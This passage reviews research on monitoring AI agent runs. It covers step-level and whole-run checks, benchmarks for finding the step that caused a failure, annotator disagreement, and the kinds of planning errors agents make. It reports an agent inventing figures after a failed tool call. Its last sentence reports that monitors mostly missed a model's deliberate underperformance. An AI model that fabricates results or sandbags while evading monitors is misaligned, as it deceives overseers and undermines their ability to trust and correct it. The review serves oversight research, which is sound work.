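A monitor needs to check both single steps and the whole run, as one recorded research task illustrates. The agent had to find two airflow figures in a YouTube video. It called a page-scrolling tool with arguments the tool does not accept, got an error, kept trying and finally invented the figures. Checks on individual steps caught the malformed call and the invented figures. Checks on the whole run caught the invented figures, the poor search and the repetition, but missed the malformed call even though it had produced an error message.

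### Finding the step that caused the failure

To fix an agent, developers need to know which error made a run fail. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) calls this the critical step, meaning the earliest step whose correction could have led to success. Annotators marked it in 486 failed runs, and seven models then tried to find it from the full record. The models identified the exact step in 42% to 53% of customer-service runs, but in only 7% to 17% of coding runs. A method that tracks whether the agent later repaired each error reached 53% on customer-service runs and 24% on coding runs.

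Newer models still often miss the decisive step in a failed run. In *CatchBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 named it in 45% of failed runs, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 named it in about half. The monitors saw at most 1,500 characters of each step, so they may have lacked some of the evidence.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a dataset that much of this work builds on. It covers 184 failures by 127 multi-agent systems. GPT-4o identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases when it read the whole record. It identified the step that caused the failure in 14.2% of cases when it read one step at a time and in about 9% when it read the whole record at once, compared with about 12% for random guessing. The dataset does not label errors by type, so it cannot show whether wrong plans are harder to locate than failed actions.

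A monitor that identifies the wrong step may still have found a real error. Qi and colleagues counted 381 errors in a sample of 50 failed runs. Of the 331 that were not critical, agents later repaired 62%, while 31% persisted to the end and 7% did no harm. A monitor can therefore flag a repaired error instead of the earlier or later one that carried through to the result.

Long records may be one reason for the low scores. Accuracy in Who&When fell to almost zero on the longest records, which had 93 to 130 steps. Deshpande and colleagues also found that all their scores correlated negatively with length. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), long runs reduced the ability to find the first error more than the ability to judge individual steps.

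Some of the drop in accuracy is inevitable, because a longer run has more steps that a model could pick by mistake. Qi and colleagues studied coding runs that averaged 120 steps and customer-service runs that averaged 29, so random guessing would find the critical step in roughly 1% of the coding runs and 3% of the customer-service runs. Relative to guessing, the best models did no worse on the coding runs than on the customer-service runs.

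The results of Guan and colleagues do not support the idea that length also widens the gap between slips and mistakes. When errors had spread over several rounds, scores for parameter errors fell slightly more than scores for wrongly ordered or linked steps, by about 2 points against 1 for DeepSeek and 8 against 4 for GPT-4o mini. But those runs were still fairly short and often contained several kinds of error. The gap could still widen in longer runs, because an error message appears right after the failed call, whereas a forgotten constraint may be a hundred steps back.

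Disagreement over the labels is another possible explanation. Annotators' agreement on the critical step (kappa) was 0.91 for the customer-service runs but 0.67 for the coding runs. The Who&When annotators were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels before discussing them.

In *TRAIL*, even faults that produce an error message can have inconsistent labels. Madvil and colleagues found a record in which an agent made the same malformed call several times. Annotators sometimes placed the error at the model's step and sometimes at the tool's, so a monitor that always chose the same place would disagree with some of the labels. The categories for planning errors also overlap. When one agent skipped a planned search and answered from memory, annotators labelled this both as drifting from the goal and as failing to follow instructions. Low scores on planning categories may partly reflect unclear definitions.

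### How often agents plan badly

Planning benchmarks measure how often models fail, but not whether a monitor would detect those failures. They are still relevant because a monitor's overall sensitivity depends on which errors are common.

*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes six planning errors: misunderstanding the goal, stopping too early or leaving out subtasks, violating a constraint, putting steps in an illogical order, misunderstanding a tool, and inventing facts. When GPT-5 wrote a complete plan in advance, 74.5% of its plans were correct, 16.4% violated a constraint, such as forgetting the quiet coach, 6.3% had faulty logic, and 2.3% misused tools. When it chose only the next action and could see earlier results, faulty logic became the most common error, at 16.3%.

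Choosing between similar tools is a frequent source of failure. In *DisasterBench*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to plan disaster-response work with 26 tools, some of them easy to confuse, such as object detectors for fog and for low light. The best model produced an exactly correct plan for 73% of tasks. The first error in a faulty plan was most often a wrong tool, rather than a wrongly connected input or output or a structural fault such as stopping early. An object detector designed for fog would probably run on a night-time image without raising an error, so this mistake could be hard to notice.

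Omissions are common too. In *MA-Bench* (2026), which tests operational planning, 60% of the required items that models got wrong were missing from the plan, and fewer than 1% contradicted the source material. Omissions made up 56% of the failures for GPT-6 Astra and 63% for Claude Fable 5.1. The classification relied on keyword rules, which left 28% of the failures unassigned.

Current models also seem to fail more often in deciding what to do than in doing it. *RoboQuest* (2026) tested models on physical tasks such as searching a room for objects. Failed actions, such as dropping an object, accounted for 23% of failures by GPT-6 Astra, 21% by Opus 5.5 and 19% by GPT-6.1 Sol. Missing evidence or a wrong decision accounted for between 64% and 72% of failures. In digital tasks, *PlanBench-XL* (2026) found that agents often made some progress, then left the valid path and failed to return,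 even when they had already found the tools they needed.

If this pattern holds in ordinary use, a monitor that mainly catches failed calls will miss most of the errors that matter. OpenAI found that its monitors mostly missed deliberate underperformance in GPT-6 Astra, although this is not an error in Reason's sense (*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, November 2026).
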